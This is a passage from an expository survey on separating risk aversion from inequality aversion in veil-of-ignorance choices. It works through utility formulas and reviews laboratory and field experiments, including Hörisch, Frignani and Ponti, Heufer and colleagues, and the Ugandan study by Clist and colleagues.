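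Fudenberg and Levine (2012) discuss this formula alongside several alternatives in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels assumed that people care about their own money and their share of the total, preferring a share of one half. By this measure, a split of 12 and 4 is as unequal as a split of 6 and 2, whereas the gap that Fehr and Schmidt use is twice as large. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used a weighted average of a person's own payoff, the smallest payoff and the total. Someone with these preferences never wants to make anyone poorer for the sake of equality, but someone described by either of the other two models might.

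The models differ in which real choices they can explain. *Social Preferences under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2012) discusses one of Charness and Rabin's experiments, in which almost half of 80 people preferred 375 points for themselves and 750 for the other person to 400 each. No values of α and β can explain this choice if we apply Fehr and Schmidt's formula directly, because it gives the chooser 25 fewer points and also leaves her behind the other person. A concern for the total can explain it, since the total rises from 800 to 1,125 points.

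### One number behind the veil

Suppose two people will get h and l, where h is the larger share, and a coin flip decides who gets which. Let Tom be neutral to risk and have Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of gaps. If he wins, his utility is h − β(h − l), and if he loses, it is l − α(h − l). The average of the two is

(h + l)/2 − (α + β)(h − l)/2

Ines cares only about her own money, but she dislikes not knowing how much she will get. The simplest way to represent this is to subtract something for the spread of the results, which for a coin flip is half the distance between them:

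(h + l)/2 − γ(h − l)/2

(In the earlier formulas, γ was the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Here it measures dislike of spread directly, so the numbers are not comparable.)

If γ equals α + β, Ines and Tom put the same value on every division they could face behind this veil, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart by varying h and l. Suppose they choose between a division of 12 and 0 and a division of 4 and 4. The unequal division is worth 6 − 6(α + β) to Tom and 6 − 6γ to Ines, and the equal one is worth 4 to both. Tom prefers the equal division when α + β is above one third, and Ines prefers it when γ is above one third.

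Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, used a formula of this kind, based on the variance of the payoffs. They interpreted its one parameter as risk aversion, inequality aversion or some combination of the two, depending on the treatment.

Adding more people behind the veil would not separate α from β, or fairness concern from risk aversion. If everyone has the same chance of each place, Tom's value becomes the average payoff minus (α + β)/2 times the average gap between pairs of people, so α and β still appear only as a sum. This formula weights payoffs by rank, like the one behind the Gini index, and a selfish gambler of the kind Yaari described could value the gamble the same way.

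Replacing Fehr and Schmidt's formula with Charness and Rabin's would not help either. With two people, the smallest payoff is the average minus half the gap, and the total is twice the average. The value behind the veil is therefore still the average minus some multiple of half the gap, apart from scale. Someone who puts half her weight on her own payoff, a quarter on the smallest payoff and a quarter on the total will choose exactly as Ines would with a γ of 0.2. She takes 12 and 0 even though she cares about the worst-off, because her concern for the total favors that option. Bolton and Ockenfels's formula has the ambiguity built in. Each additional unit of a person's own money adds less value than the last, which also makes the person risk-averse once we average over a coin flip.

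Ines would never choose to destroy money behind the veil, but Tom might. A coefficient of 1 gives maximin, since the average minus half the gap is l. With a γ above 1, Ines would turn down a free coin flip for 12 or nothing, which makes no sense for someone who cares only about her own money. But Tom's α + β can reasonably exceed 1, in which case he would rather both people got nothing than that one got 12 and the other nothing. Saito notes that Fehr and Schmidt assumed an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 for 30% of people, and to such a person 12 and 0 is worth −3.6. An experimenter could therefore offer people the chance to destroy money behind the veil, and anyone who took it would reveal a concern about the gap. But the test would miss people with a moderate concern, who would choose 4 and 4 over 12 and 0 but would not destroy money.

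### Subtracting the lottery

A better method is to give each person a second choice without the stranger, like the one in which Ines kept a sure 4 and Tom flipped for 12 or 0. This *matched lottery* gives the chooser the same chances as the choice behind the veil but affects nobody else, so α and β drop out of Tom's formula while Ines's stays the same.

The lottery is also useful for people who have both motives. If the two simply add, such a person values the veil at

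(h + l)/2 − (γ + α + β)(h − l)/2

and the matched lottery at (h + l)/2 − γ(h − l)/2. Suppose Mara thinks that 12 and 0 behind the veil is exactly as good as 3 each. Then 6 minus 6 times her coefficient equals 3, so the coefficient is 0.5. On her own, she thinks the coin flip is exactly as good as a sure 4.8, so γ is 0.2. Subtracting gives an α + β of 0.3. Heufer, Shachat and Xu, in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, use the same comparison, with an investment problem and a distribution problem that offer a person identical chances.

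Subtraction does not show how the 0.3 divides between α and β. Mara may have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0, in which case she dislikes being behind but doesn't mind being ahead. Or both may be 0.15. The difference matters if we want to learn moral principles from her. If her β is 0, her "fairness concern" disappears once she knows she will be the one with 12, and many of us would call it envy.

To separate the two, an experimenter has to tell people their positions. Someone who would rather have 1 each than 2 for herself and 12 for the other person has an α above 0.1. Someone who would rather have 11 each than 12 for herself and nothing for the other person has a β above 1/12, at least on Fehr and Schmidt's formula. (She may just like the larger total. Anyone with a β below one half will make a sacrifice to help someone poorer only if the other person gains more than she loses, so a small β is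 always hard to tell from a liking for efficiency.)

Another option is to use a biased coin. If Tom has a nine-in-ten chance of the larger share, each dollar of the gap lowers his utility by 0.9β + 0.1α on average. With a one-in-ten chance, it lowers his utility by 0.1β + 0.9α. Measuring both averages is enough to solve for α and β. Ines's worry shrinks to zero as the result becomes certain, while Tom minds the gap even when he knows which side of it he is on. But a biased coin no longer treats the two people alike before the flip, which adds a new reason to choose equality.

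The calculation also assumes that the motives add, and they may not. Mara might first judge how good each result is, with the gap included, and then dislike the spread between those judgements. Suppose her α is 0.3, her β is 0.1 and her γ is 0.5. Winning the 12 is then worth 10.8 to her and losing is worth −3.6. These values are further apart than 12 and 0, mainly because losing also means being behind, so her caution lowers the veil's value by more. The average is 3.6, and her caution subtracts γ times half the distance, which is 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6, so the veil is worth nothing to her. That gives a total coefficient of 1. Subtracting the 0.5 measured by the matched lottery leaves an estimate of 0.5 for α + β, when the true value is 0.4.

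In general the error is γ(α − β), which is zero only for people who are risk-neutral or who mind being ahead as much as being behind. We can't tell from the two tasks which way Mara combines her motives.

### Fair chances and fair results

So far Tom has judged *ex post* fairness, by looking at the gap after the coin lands. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi concerned *ex ante* fairness. He argued that flipping a coin for a prize can be better than giving it to someone outright. In Mark Machina's later version, a parent has one treat for two children, Ann and Bob, and would rather flip a coin than choose between them, even though she doesn't mind which child gets it.

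The parent's preference conflicts with the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. If A is at least as good as B, the axiom requires a coin flip between A and C to be at least as good as a coin flip between B and C, for any C. Let A be "Bob gets the treat", B be "Ann gets the treat", and C be the same as A. Because the parent is indifferent between A and B, a flip between Ann and Bob must be exactly as good as a flip between Bob and Bob, which just gives Bob the treat.

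Fudenberg and Levine show that a person with a stake in the result faces the same problem. Suppose I think 8 for me and 5 for you is at least as good as 7 each. Now suppose we flip a coin. On heads, I get 1,000 and you get nothing. On tails, we get whichever of the two divisions I choose. I might choose 7 each because you already bear such a bad risk on heads. But the result on heads is the same whatever I choose, so under the axiom it must not affect my choice.

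Fehr and Schmidt's formula covers only results that are certain, but there are two obvious ways to extend it to lotteries. The first is to apply it to each possible result and then average, as in the derivation above. This obeys the independence axiom and leaves out *ex ante* fairness. The second is to work out each person's average payoff and apply the formula to those averages, which captures *ex ante* fairness but leaves out *ex post* fairness. Behind an even-chance veil, both people have the same average payoff, so the second method gives zero inequality and the chooser takes whichever division has the higher total. Because the veil always gives people equal chances, choices made behind it can't show whether anyone cares about equal chances.

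Fudenberg and Levine's other result bears directly on the matched lottery. If Tom prefers a *common gamble*, in which he and the stranger win or lose together, to one in which either wins at the other's expense, how much he likes a gamble depends on what the stranger gets in each outcome. They prove that someone who cares about *ex post* fairness in this way cannot rank gambles over their own money without regard to what the other person gets in each outcome, provided that their preferences are transitive and they don't care whether heads or tails brings a given result. A lottery that Tom plays alone therefore measures his caution in one particular setting. Using that measure for subtraction behind the veil assumes that the stranger adds something separate and leaves γ unchanged.

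Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two extensions. He imagines a man who finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly, and feel guilty, or flip a coin with his brother, and perhaps feel envy. In Saito's model, a lottery p has the value

V(p) = δ U(average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × average of U(payoffs)

where U is Fehr and Schmidt's formula and δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. A man with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 flips the coin only if his δ is at least 0.875. That is a lot of concern for equal chances, but people do make such choices. Saito cites an experiment in which 60 people could take a euro, give it to the Red Cross or let chance decide between the two with equal odds, and a quarter of them left it to chance.

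The model changes what the subtraction rule recovers. Saito's working paper gives the value of an even-chance veil as the average minus (1 − δ)(α + β)(h − l)/2. A risk-neutral person with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.75 therefore has a coefficient of (1 − δ)(α + β) = 0.2 behind the veil. This is below the one third at which people switch, so she chooses 12 and 0. The matched lottery correctly shows no risk aversion, and the experimenter records a fairness concern of 0.2, whereas choices without risk would have given 0.8.

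Saito also describes how to measure δ once we know α and β from choices without risk. Suppose this woman gets 10 whatever happens, and a coin flip decides whether the other person gets 20 or nothing. If she cared only about results, this would be as good to her as 6 each. If she cared only about chances, it would be as good as 10 each, because both people get 10 on average. With a δ of 0.75, it is as good as 9 each. Her own payoff never varies, so fear for her own money can't explain how she values the gamble.

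In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) object that the model requires people who care more about equal chances to also tolerate more risk. They looked for this link in an experiment and didn't find it.

People may also flip coins for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, propose that a selfish person feels uncomfortable committing to keep everything when a generous option is available, and leaves the decision partly to chance to ease this discomfort. They suggest distinguishing the two motives by changing the available options, because a concern for equal chances depends only on the lottery a person picks, while the discomfort depends on the most generous option available. Adding an option to give everything away could therefore make an even split more popular,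 even if hardly anyone gives everything away. They also report that Saito's model explained only 27% of the 104 participants in a 2025 experiment. The model allows people to mix at most two divisions, and most participants spread their chances over more than two.

Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, argue that a person who wants equal chances need not give up expected utility altogether. They compare a game between Alice and Bob with a decision in which Alice has the same options and payoffs but faces chance instead of Bob. Her *social utility* is her utility in the game minus her utility in the decision. This generalizes the subtraction rule.

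In their example, Alice chooses between an option that pays her 5 on average and one that pays her 15, while Bob gets 10 on average either way. If she mixes them evenly, both people average 10. Alice loses 1 unit of utility whenever the average payoffs differ, so in the game the two options are worth 4 and 14 to her. If she obeys expected utility in the game, the mixture must be worth 9. The mixture involves no inequality, so it must also be worth 9 when she decides alone. But the two options are worth 5 and 15 to her when she is alone, so under expected utility an even mixture would be worth 10. Alice can therefore satisfy expected utility in the game only if she dislikes randomizing when she is alone, by exactly as much as she likes it for Bob's sake. If she obeys expected utility in both settings, the conflict returns, because the mixture would have to be worth both 9 and 10.

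It is hard to see why anyone's dislike of randomizing would match their taste for fairness so closely. But the example is a useful warning to experimenters that a person whose choices among social lotteries obey expected utility may still care about equal chances, and that some of the caution people show in a matched lottery may be a dislike of randomizing.

### Predicting veil choices from other choices

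In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) proved that, under certain assumptions, a person's preferences in two other kinds of choice determine how she ranks the options behind the veil: gambles in which only she can win anything, and riskless divisions in which she knows her position.

The proof relies on the *selfish equivalent* of an outcome, the amount that would be just as good for the chooser if everyone else got nothing. Take the person from earlier who puts half her weight on her own payoff, a quarter on the smallest payoff and a quarter on the total. For her, having 12 while the other person gets nothing is equivalent to 12. Having nothing while the other person gets 12 is equivalent to 4, because she also values the total. Having 4 each is equivalent to about 6.67. Choosing behind the veil between a 12/0 split and a 4/4 split is therefore the same to her as choosing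 between a coin flip for 12 or 4 and a sure 6.67, with the other person getting nothing in either case. If her coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, the flip is worth about 6.93 and she chooses the unequal division, but if it is 2, the flip is worth only 6 and she chooses equality.

The matched lottery, which would pay 12 or 0, differs from this private gamble. With a coefficient of 1, she would take a sure 4 over that lottery, because the logarithm makes an income of zero infinitely bad. An experimenter who subtracted one result from the other would conclude that she dislikes equality, when she only minds a loss less if the money goes to another person than if it goes to nobody.

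Kariv and Zame need three assumptions. The first, which limits spite, is that the chooser considers no division worse than everyone getting nothing. The second, which limits altruism, is that for every division there is some amount of money she would like at least as much if she alone received it. The third, *weak independence*, is that if we replace each result in a lottery with one she likes at least as much, she likes the new lottery at least as much as the old one. This is weaker than expected utility, so she can have almost any attitude to risk.

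The limit on spite rules out every Fehr–Schmidt chooser with an α above 0. Such a person would rather everyone had nothing than have nothing herself while someone else has 12, and no private winnings, however small, are as bad for her as that second outcome. Kariv and Zame illustrate the problem with two people who care only about their lead over the other person. For the first, a deficit of 12 is as bad as a lead of 12 is good, and for the second it is twice as bad. They make the same choices in every private gamble with winnings, because neither can fall behind, and in every riskless division, because both want the biggest lead they can get. Behind the veil, the first is indifferent between a division of 12 and 0 and one of 4 and 4, while the second strictly prefers 4 and 4. Private gambles with real losses could reveal the difference, but few experimenters take money from their participants.

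There is also the practical difficulty that the theorem's private gambles include other people, who get nothing, while most laboratory lotteries involve no one else. This makes no difference for Ines, but Tom may enjoy winning 12 more when no one else is involved than when he is next to someone who got nothing.

Weak independence rules out the preference of the parent who would rather flip a coin. If a man likes keeping a Super Bowl ticket at least as much as giving it to his brother, the assumption requires him to like keeping it at least as much as flipping a coin for it. Feldman and López Vargas make the same criticism of later work by Zame, Kariv and others. That work became *Linking Social and Personal Preferences* (Zame, Tungodden and colleagues, 2026), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for linking the different kinds of choice and tests them in an experiment.

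Harsanyi and Rawls treated preferences about risk as matters of taste but held preferences behind the veil of ignorance to a higher standard of rationality. Kariv and Zame argued that if a person's tastes about risk and about other people's money determine what she chooses behind the veil, her choice is at least as arbitrary as those tastes. This argument works against anyone who expects the veil to turn ordinary preferences into moral ones. Kariv and Zame describe their set-up as Harsanyi's, but the argument has less force against him because their chooser keeps her own tastes in every position, while his observer does not.

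## Experiments that pair each choice with a matching lottery

Early laboratory tests of Rawls's theory used a veil of ignorance but no matching lottery. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked groups to agree on a principle for distributing income under conditions that resembled the original position. Rawls's theory predicts unanimous agreement on the difference principle. The groups did agree, but they overwhelmingly preferred to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income.

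To see why this doesn't reveal a motive, suppose five people choose among three sets of incomes, in thousands:

| Option | Incomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 20, 30, 40, 52 | 30 |
| B | 14, 20, 27, 33, 41 | 27 |
| C | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 18 |

A group that insists on a floor of 12 will pick B. Ines would vote for that floor because A gives her a one-in-five chance of ending up with 8, and she would vote against C because it lowers her average outcome too much. Someone who thinks nobody should have to live on 8, but also wants others to prosper, would vote the same way for their sake. Choosing B is therefore consistent with either motive, but it is evidence against maximin, which requires C whether the motive is caution or fairness.

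In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued that such experiments could make progress on questions of fairness that philosophers had failed to settle, by showing what people choose when they reason impartially. By this they meant setting aside one's own interests and giving balanced weight to everyone's. But a veil doesn't make someone like Ines give any weight to the other four people.

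They also thought group discussion was essential, since one person can't fully appreciate the values and experiences of others. But discussion makes the motives even harder to identify, because a member who wants insurance can argue for the floor by appealing to fairness. Researchers in Poland repeated the experiment, and students there also chose an average with a floor. This replication can't separate the motives, since either one would produce the same result.

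### The same pie, with and without a stranger

To subtract a person's caution from her choice behind the veil, an experimenter needs to know how she gambles alone. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, measured both with students at the University of Mannheim. (The final version appeared in 2010 under the name Schildberg-Hörisch.)

Each decision concerned a pie of 12 units, worth a euro each. One position starts with the whole pie and the other with nothing. The participant decides how many units to transfer, and half of whatever she transfers disappears. If she transfers 4, the positions get 8 and 2. If she transfers 8, both get 4. Her menu therefore runs from 12 and 0, the highest total, to 4 and 4, the two divisions that Ines and Tom considered. (She could transfer more than 8, but that would only bring back inequality and waste more of the pie.)

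Hörisch used three treatments. In the *dictator game*, a standard experiment in which one person divides money and the other has no say, the participant knows that she starts with the money. In the veil treatment, she chooses the transfer first, and then chance assigns her and a stranger to the two positions with even odds. In the lottery treatment, she faces the same options and odds, but nobody occupies the other position and the experimenter keeps its money. The lottery instructions described the outcome as depending on whether a die roll was odd or even, and didn't mention a second person.

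The loss of half the transfer matters because without it, every division would pay 6 on average, and anyone even slightly risk averse would choose 6 and 6 when alone. She could not choose a more equal division behind the veil, however much she cared about equality. With the loss, each unit she transfers lowers her average payoff by a quarter of a unit, so most people only partly even out their two possible payoffs when alone and can still choose a more equal division behind the veil.

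The menu also gives a rough measure of risk aversion. If a person considers only this money and has constant relative risk aversion, she transfers 4 units when her coefficient is 0.5 and 6 units when it is 1. Because transfers come in whole units, a coefficient of about 4 is enough for her to choose 4 and 4. That is strong risk aversion, but far from the infinite risk aversion that critics of maximin have attributed to anyone who chooses this.

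| Average transfer | Dictator game | Lottery | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.61 | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |

Most of the increase from the dictator game to the veil therefore also appears in the lottery, where there is no one to be fair to. The stranger's presence added 0.41 units on average. Without the lottery, an experimenter might have concluded that hiding people's positions makes them much fairer.

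The stranger made a bigger difference at the equal end of the menu. The share of people choosing 4 and 4 rose from 4.2% in the lottery to 13.7% behind the veil, and among women from 5.1% to 25%. Fourteen people chose 4 and 4 behind the veil but not in the lottery, and at most four did the reverse. If the stranger made no difference and people were just inconsistent, we would expect about as many to switch in each direction. Hörisch concluded that someone can follow Rawls's rule without being extremely cautious, and these fourteen people are decent evidence for that, though they are a small minority. She noted that no group in the 1987 experiments by Frohlich and his co-authors chose the distribution with the highest minimum.

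### Comparing people with themselves

Whether the 0.41 units count as a real effect depends on the comparison. Hörisch collected 167 lottery choices and 131 veil choices, and 131 people made both. When she tested the two sets of choices as if they came from different people, a *between-subject* comparison, the p-value was 0.203, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if the stranger had no effect. When she compared each of the 131 people's two choices, a *within-subject* comparison, the p-value was 0.037.

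The tests can disagree because people differ so much in their caution. Suppose four people transfer 0, 2, 5 and 7 units when alone and 1, 3, 6 and 8 behind the veil. The averages are 3.5 and 4.5. If the choices came from eight different people, this one-unit gap would be weak evidence of an effect, since choices within each group differ by as much as seven units. But when we match each person's two choices, we see that all four transferred exactly one unit more behind the veil.

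In the within-subject comparison, 35% of Hörisch's participants transferred more behind the veil than they had alone, 21% transferred less, and 44% transferred the same amount. Among women, 60% transferred more, compared with 24% of men. Another 23% of men transferred less, so the men's average barely changed even though almost half of them made a different choice. Hörisch described the men as mostly insuring themselves. That fits the 53% who didn't change, but it may be wrong about the others. Each participant made only one choice per treatment, so we can't tell whether the men who changed had opposite views about strangers or just chose a little differently the second time.

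The difference between the sexes is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. The effect was significant for women (p = 0.006) and far from significant for men (p = 0.790), but these separate tests don't show whether women responded more than men. Hörisch tested that directly in a regression, and the result was borderline (p = 0.053).

The size of a person's move is also a poor guide to the strength of her concern for fairness. In the simple formulas that subtract a multiple of half the gap, each transferred unit lowers the average payoff by 0.25 and half the gap by 0.75. People should therefore transfer 8 if their coefficients for caution and fairness add up to more than one third, and nothing if the sum is less. With a fairness coefficient of 0.3, someone whose caution coefficient is 0.2 would jump from 0 to 8 when the stranger arrives, while someone whose caution coefficient is 0.4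 would transfer 8 both times and look indifferent to the stranger. About 60% of the choices were at neither extreme, so these straight-line formulas describe most participants badly. We can infer the direction of a person's concern from a move from 3 units to 5, but not α + β.

### Different people in each treatment

Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, ran a similar experiment with 192 students at the University of Alicante and concluded that fairness added almost nothing. In each of 24 rounds, a student chose one of four options, each with a larger and a smaller prize. For 72 students, it was known in advance which prize in each option would be theirs and which would go to another student. Another 72 made the same choices without knowing which prize they would get, and the remaining 48 chose among the same pairs of prizes as private lotteries.

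For each treatment, Frignani and Ponti estimated how much the average student disliked spread between the prizes. Their formula takes the student's own prize (or the average of the two prizes, if she doesn't know which is hers) and subtracts γ times the standard deviation, which for two prizes is half the gap. The estimated γ was 0.267 when students knew their positions, 0.347 behind the veil and 0.316 in the lottery. With these estimates, prizes of 12 and 0 are worth 3.9 behind the veil and 4.1 in the lottery, while prizes of 4 and 4 are worth 4 in both. Frignani and Ponti could not reject the hypothesis that the veil and lottery coefficients were equal, and in the version published in 2012 they concluded that we can "simply rely on risk aversion" to explain choices behind the veil.

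The experiment did not find a difference, and its estimates are precise enough to be strong evidence against a large average effect among these students. The subtraction rule gives an average fairness concern of 0.347 − 0.316 = 0.031, and the standard errors imply a range of about −0.01 to 0.07 for the true figure.

The small size of the effect is harder to explain, because students who knew their positions did care about the gap. If the two motives simply added, the coefficient behind the veil should have been around 0.316 + 0.267 = 0.58, but it was far lower. The students may have cared about *ex ante* fairness, which choices behind an even-chance veil can't reveal. Risk aversion would then explain those choices even though the students cared about fairness.

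Answers to a questionnaire also complicate the conclusion. Students who took more risks in a separate set of lotteries were more tolerant of spread both behind the veil and in the private lottery, but not when they knew their positions, which supports the risk explanation. The questionnaire also described two secretaries of the same age doing the same job, where the faster, more efficient one earned 20 euros a week more. Students who considered this difference unfair were more averse to spread behind the veil, though not in the lottery. The effect was small (0.06), but it is what we would expect if fairness influenced some choices behind the veil. Women were slightly less averse to spread than men behind the veil, unlike in Mannheim.

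The payment rule may have weakened both risk aversion and concern for fairness. Frignani and Ponti paid students for all 24 rounds, so a student who got the smaller prize in one round could expect to do better in others. She therefore had less reason to fear any single draw, or to worry that it would leave someone much poorer at the end.

The more basic problem is that no student was in more than one treatment. Frignani and Ponti looked beyond the averages by estimating a coefficient for each student, and found that 54% were averse to spread behind the veil and 52% in the lottery. But these shares could be similar even if adding the stranger changed every student's aversion, because half of the lottery group might have been more averse behind the veil and the other half less.

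### Forty pairs of choices for each person

Heufer and colleagues found something close to this in an experiment with 92 students at Xiamen University. Each student faced 40 menus twice, once as a private lottery and once behind a veil with another student. The sums ranged from 50 to 260 yuan. On some menus, a student could move money from the high position to the low position without loss, while on others each yuan added to the low position took up to 5 from the high one. Students chose with a slider while a pie chart showed how the two rewards and their total changed. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the 80 decisions at random and paid only that one.

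Heufer and colleagues report in their 2022 draft that students gave the low position an average of 30.38 in the lottery and 30.26 behind the veil. The difference is not statistically significant. An experimenter who looked only at averages would have agreed with Frignani and Ponti.

But 40 pairs of choices are enough to test each student separately. Behind the veil, 24 students gave reliably more to the low position than they had when alone, and 17 gave reliably less. The other 51 showed no clear difference. One student put almost all the money on the lucky outcome when gambling alone but divided it nearly equally behind the veil. Another insured heavily when alone, even at a high price, but chose very unequal divisions with large totals behind the veil.

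Opposite changes like these can cancel out in the average. If 24 of the 92 people each give 5 more and 17 each give 7 less, the changes add up to 120 and −119, so the average hardly moves. That average is correct for the group but describes few of the people whom the stranger affected. Chance alone can't easily explain these results, since 92 separate tests at the usual 5% level should produce only about five false positives.

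Fatigue, learning or a change of mood could still explain some of them. Students finished all 40 decisions of one kind before starting the other, so anyone who became more or less cautious during the session would appear to have responded to the stranger. Half of the sessions began with the lotteries and half with the veil, which keeps a change shared across students from distorting the average, but individual students could still be misclassified. The experimenters could have measured how often this happens by having some students complete the same lotteries twice.

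The 51 students with no clear difference are also a mixed group. Heufer and colleagues call them egoists, but the group also includes any student whose choices are erratic, whatever her views, and any who gives more to the low position when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. Heufer and colleagues therefore used another method that doesn't rely on averages. Suppose a student gambling alone chooses 6 and 3 over 10 and 1, but behind the veil chooses 10 and 1 over 6 and 3. She accepts more spread for a higher total when somebody else gets the other share. If she does this at least once and never the reverse, the method classifies her as leaning towards the total.

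The counts depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Students | Towards equality | Towards the total | No clear difference | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 92 | 24 | 17 | 51 | – |
| Reversals between menus | 92 | 30 | 26 | 16 | 20 |
| Reversals, with a 5% allowance for inconsistency | 92 | 13 | 13 | 65 | 1 |
| Fitted utility curves | 64 | 16 | 10 | 38 | – |
| Fitted curves, if people may misjudge the odds | 64 | 11 | 9 | 44 | – |

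The fitted curves cover only 64 students because the others were too inconsistent or varied their choices too little for a reliable estimate. For these 64, the median coefficient of relative risk aversion was 1.04 in the lotteries, and the same curve fitted to their choices behind the veil gave a median of 1.16. Most of them chose as if the good outcome were more likely than the bad one. Once the model allowed for this optimism, both medians rose to about 1.8. Estimates of risk aversion therefore depend on whether we assume that people treat the two outcomes as equally likely.

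Under all five methods, some people lean toward the total and others toward equality, which is good evidence that both kinds exist. Estimates of how common they are vary by method. Without an allowance for inconsistency, only 17% of students appear indifferent to the other person, and with a 5% allowance, 71% do. The two main methods seldom give opposite directions for the same student, though. Of the 41 students with a reliable average difference, only one switched from favoring the total to favoring equality when the method changed, and nobody switched the other way.

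Heufer and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that students' social preferences were unrelated to their attitudes to risk, which was their other main result. Students who leaned towards equality, towards a larger total or neither way made similar choices in the private lotteries (p = 0.16) but very different ones behind the veil. If this is right, we can't correct for caution by asking people whether they like taking risks and assuming that the cautious ones are also the fair ones. Frignani and Ponti had suspected a link because their risk measure predicted choices behind the veil, but risk attitudes will predict those choices even if they are unrelated to fairness, since everyone behind the veil is also taking a gamble.

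### Winning together or at each other's expense

A private lottery removes both the inequality and the other person from a choice behind the veil. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, kept the other person and changed only how the two people's results were connected. They ran the experiment with 320 adults from 20 villages in eastern Uganda. The average payment was almost three days' local wages, so the stakes were higher than in most student experiments.

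Participants chose one of eight lotteries, all with even odds. The safest paid 7,000 shillings for certain, a middle one paid 4,000 or 14,000, and the riskiest paid nothing or 22,000. After a first choice that affected only themselves, they chose lotteries that also applied to an anonymous partner. An enumerator explained the draw using a red ball for the low amount and a white ball for the high amount. Under "pick once", a single ball decided both people's results, so they shared one gamble. Under "different", one person drew a ball and the partner got the one left in the bag, so one of them always got the high amount and the other the low amount. Under "pick twice", they drew separately.

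"Different" is the ordinary veil of ignorance for two people. "Pick once" gives the chooser the same chances and also affects the partner, but both always get equal results. A participant who dislikes unequal results should therefore choose a safer lottery under "different" than under "pick once". Unlike a comparison with the private lottery, this one doesn't assume that she is as careful when only her own money is at stake as when someone else's is too.

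When the results were opposite, about 33% of participants chose a safer lottery, 26% chose the same one, and 41% chose a riskier one. Clist and colleagues call the last group inequality-seeking and say that earlier experiments had largely overlooked such people. They had expected that some villagers might welcome a neighbor's success instead of resenting it, perhaps because successful people in these communities share with others.

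The 41% is weak evidence because mostly random choices could produce a similar figure. If everyone had picked lotteries at random, about 44% would have counted as inequality-seeking, 44% as inequality-averse and 12.5% as indifferent. Clist and colleagues report these benchmarks and reject purely random choice, mainly because so many participants chose the same lottery twice. But if 15% of people always chose the same lottery in both conditions and everyone else picked at random, 26% would appear indifferent and 37% would fall into each of the other types, which is quite close to the real figures. Under the same assumption, about 49% would fall into the same type with two different partners, compared with only a slim majority in the experiment.

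The villagers were probably not picking at random, since their two choices were usually close together. But with choices that close, a small slip could change how a villager was classified. Of the 236 people whom Clist and colleagues classified as averse or seeking, 98 had moved by only one lottery. Clist and colleagues simulated additional mistakes and found that the shares hardly changed, but that result can't be used to estimate how large the groups would be without the noise already in the choices.

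Even for people who reliably took more risk when the results were opposite, a taste for inequality is only one possible explanation. With the riskiest lottery, "different" guarantees the pair a total of 22,000, whereas "pick once" gives them either 44,000 or nothing. Someone who strongly wants to avoid both people getting nothing will be more careful under "pick once", even if she has no taste for inequality. Clist and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they describe as risk aversion about the sum of the two payments. Such aversion makes sense for two people who may later help each other. The common gamble therefore removes one source of confusion but introduces another, because it puts the pair's total at risk and the veil does not.

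### Caring about the other person's risk

The private lottery has the opposite weakness. Once the experiment includes a stranger, the participant is also choosing the stranger's risk. A participant in Mannheim who transferred 3 units when alone and 5 behind the veil may think, as Buchak does, that gambling for someone else calls for more caution, and may have no objection to unequal results.

Some kinds of concern would not have this effect. Suppose the participant adds the stranger's expected utility to her own and assumes the stranger shares her attitude to risk. The stranger faces the same two amounts at the same odds, so the sum is twice her own expected utility, and she makes the same choice as when she is alone. Concern for the stranger's risk changes her choice only if she thinks the stranger is more or less cautious than she is, or if she applies a stricter standard when choosing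 for other people.

To check the part about differing caution, Hörisch asked participants whether they thought they had transferred more or less than the average person in the lottery. Their answers didn't explain how their choices changed behind the veil. This is some evidence against the idea that people were adjusting to what they thought the stranger wanted. It doesn't address Buchak's stricter standard, which applies when we don't know what the other person wants.

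Heufer and colleagues dismiss the problem by pointing to experiments in which people chose gambles first for themselves and then for themselves and another person together. When people could only gain, most of these studies found no difference between the two sets of choices, but two did. In all of them, though, both people won or lost together. Someone may take her usual risks when she would share the other person's bad luck, but still hesitate when she might profit from it.

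The Ugandan experiment allows a more direct check because the same people chose alone, in a common gamble ("pick once") and with opposite results ("different"). On a scale from 0 for the riskiest lottery to 7 for the safest, their average choice was 3.50 alone. When they first chose for a partner as well, it was 4.02 in the common gamble and 3.67 with opposite results. They were therefore more cautious by 0.52 when a partner shared their result, and less cautious by 0.35 when the results were opposite instead of shared. A researcher with only the private lottery and the veil would have compared 3.50 with 3.67 and concluded that people disliked inequality a little.

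These amounts measure the two motives only roughly. The choice made alone always came first, so some of the 0.52 could be an order effect. The 0.35 did not reappear when participants chose again with a new partner; the averages were then 3.82 under "pick once" and 3.89 under "different". Still, the extra caution in the common gamble can't come from a dislike of unequal results, because that gamble always gives both people the same amount. In an experiment without a common gamble, this caution would have counted as fairness concern.

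## Experiments in which people choose for others

An experimenter can remove the risk to a person's own payment, rather than measure her caution and subtract it from her choice behind the veil. A planner who chooses for others and receives a fixed payment has no selfish reason to prefer 4 and 4 to 12 and 0. If people choose equal divisions behind the veil mainly because they fear getting the smaller share, planners should choose less equal ones.

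### Removing the stake

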